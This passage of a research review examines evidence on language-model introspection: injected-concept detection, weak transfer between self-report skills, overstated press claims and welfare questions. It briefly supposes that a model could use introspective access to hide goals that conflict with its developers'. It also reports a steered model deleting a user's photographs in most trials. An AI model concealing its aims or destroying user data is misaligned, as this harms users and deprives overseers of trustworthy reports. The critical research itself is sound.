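The evidence that two kinds of introspection occur together is strongest for detection and identification, at least in some models. Gemma3-27B names most of the injections it reports, and Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned models learned both skills. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the best rate at which those fine-tuned models identified new concepts was 71.2%. Because they were trained for the purpose, their results show that one model can do both, but not that learning to detect is enough to learn to identify.

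### Does training in one kind improve another?

Training one ability and measuring another is a more informative test. Geiping did this with LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small mixture-of-experts model. He trained it to report internal quantities, then gave it a version of the injection test and a self-prediction test based on work by Binder and colleagues.

| What the model learned to report | Claims on injection trials | Claims on clean trials | Self-prediction accuracy |
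|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Expert routing | 1.2% | 0% | 39.6% |
| Next-token predictions | 20.6% | 34.9% | 38.4% |
| Logit-lens readings | 4.3% | 4.0% | 39.6% |
| All of these | 11.5% | 8.0% | 39.9% |

The rise from 0% to 20.6% is not good evidence of transfer, because the model had become more willing to claim an injection and did so even more often on clean trials, which had none. After training on all the quantities, it claimed an injection 3.5 points more often when there was one than when there wasn't, but this difference could be noise unless the test was large. Geiping describes injection awareness as mostly unaffected. None of the four kinds of training improved self-prediction.

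Training the model to report its next-token probabilities and entropy did not improve its confidence estimates on trivia questions, even though the two skills are closely related. Its confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the AUC falling from 0.78 to 0.75.

These results bear on a 2023 proposal by Ethan Perez and Robert Long. As Geiping describes it, they suggested training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, hoping the models would then give better self-reports on questions nobody can check. The results are weak evidence against that hope because they come from one small model, and a larger model or a wider range of questions might give a different outcome.

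Hahami and colleagues are more optimistic. Training their smallest Llama model to find an injection also helped it compare the strengths of two injections, and they suggest that the model learned a general mechanism for reading disturbances in its own activations.

The gain in its average score is hard to interpret because the score started well below 50%. Each pair of sentences appears twice, with the strengths swapped, so a model that ignores the injections and always answers "1" scores 50%. The untrained model averaged 30.2%, so either it tended to choose the *weaker* injection or something went wrong with its answers. Since the average ended barely above 50%, the training may mostly have removed that error. Its best score is better evidence, because it rose from 49.9% to 100%. The two larger Llama models could already reach 100% at their best settings, and their averages rose by at most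 0.9 and 4.0 points with the same range of injection layers.

Training two abilities together can also make one worse. When Hahami and colleagues required the three models to name the concept as well as find the sentence, average accuracy at finding the sentence fell from 60.6% to 55.5% in the smallest model, from 34.7% to 20.2% in the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 28.3% to 21.4% in the largest.

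Transfer can be poor even within one kind of introspection. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, a small adapter learned to report certain injected states and was then tested on states outside its training. It reported many of these as "nothing", especially in Llama, and mostly gave the others the name of a similar state from its training.

### Claims that go further than the measurements

The term "introspection" makes it easy to describe a narrow result too broadly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, for example, apply it to signals that do not appear in the model's answer. A narrower description of their result is that the injection left a decodable signal, which also affected the answer under some other prompts.

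Rivera and Africa present trained detection of steering as a "concrete, verifiable form of privileged access". Their models have an advantage over anyone who sees only the text, but a linear probe has access to the same signal, and the models detect mainly vectors that resemble those they were trained on. Rivera and Africa established that fine-tuning can teach a model to report one particular family of interventions.

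In a self-prediction experiment in *Me, Myself, and π*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use words from a set of 50 random labels as the first or second word of its answers. The model then learned to answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although its training included none. The paper suggests that the model had associated the labels with the prompts, and offers this as an explanation for "current introspective capabilities". This is a good explanation for forecasts of trained words, but it can't explain how a model detects an injection, because the text is the same whether or not a researcher has injected anything.

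Researchers sometimes draw incompatible conclusions from one result. In their main text, Hahami and colleagues treat the 0.999 correlation between the injection question and factual questions as proof that Llama-3.1-8B is biased towards "yes". In an appendix, they cite a correlation of the same size as confirmation that the model is genuinely sensitive to the injection. The first interpretation is right, because a push towards "yes" is not evidence of detection if the injection pushes the model equally towards "yes" on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

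Press reports go further, inferring from a model's detection of planted thoughts that it can identify its own. *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, takes its title from an answer Opus 4.1 gave after researchers injected the concept "betrayal". The model wrote that the thought felt sudden and disconnected from the conversation. Lindsey cautions that only the detection and the name of the concept can be verified in such answers, and that the rest, which here includes the words "intrusive thought", may be embellishment suggested by the prompt.

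The article reports the failure rate of about 80% and Lindsey's remark that there is no clear trend across models. A reader objected that the quotation was still misleading, because the researchers had chosen "betrayal" and other concepts would have produced less sinister answers. The experiment supports the less dramatic headline that two Claude models sometimes report and name injected concepts when told to expect them.

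For the IBM article *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, Brodsky asked several of the company's researchers about the same experiment. Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy said that if a model could recognise its own bad thought, people could stop the thought before it reached the user. Kush Varshney said that a system that can explain its actions is easier to audit. Both statements are conditional, and the experiment does not establish either condition. It measured whether models report a concept that doesn't fit the conversation, but a harmful plan may fit. If a user asks for malware, thoughts about malware fit the request, so there is no reason for a detector of misplaced concepts to flag them.

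Ramamurthy, of IBM, said that "awareness" here means only sensing a discrepancy, and that the next question is whether models do this in everyday tasks. Varshney, also of IBM, warned that a model may invent a reason for its output, so people have to interpret what it reports. Brodsky writes that larger models showed stronger introspective signals. That is true of the two best models, but Lindsey found no strong relationship between capability and detection among the others.

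Hahami and colleagues similarly suggest that a model with reliable introspection could flag its own deceptive reasoning before it causes harm. But their models learned to give the number of a sentence, and the researchers say it is an open question whether this training would help with anomalous reasoning in natural settings. A model would also have to be honest about what it found. Lindsey points out that a model with real introspective access might use it to hide a conflict between its aims and those of its developers, so researchers might need "lie detectors" to check its reports.

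Both a self-report and the lack of one can mislead someone judging a model's welfare. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* tested a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had identified as representing pain. With this direction injected, Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet when it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under a sadness direction. A probe could tell the two states apart almost perfectly. The lack of a report is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent in this model.

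These results also do not establish that the model suffers. When the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models completed the words "I feel:" under the pain direction, they often wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless". None of the 160 completions, under any direction or strength, contained a word for physical pain. It is therefore unclear what the direction represents, and one published critique argues that it only signals a topic. Lindsey also advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his own results, because theories of consciousness differ on whether introspection is relevant.

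Training a model to report the state doesn't settle the question either. The adapter in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* learned the word "pain" from the researchers' labels. If they had labelled the same states "sadness", it would presumably have learned to say "sadness" instead.
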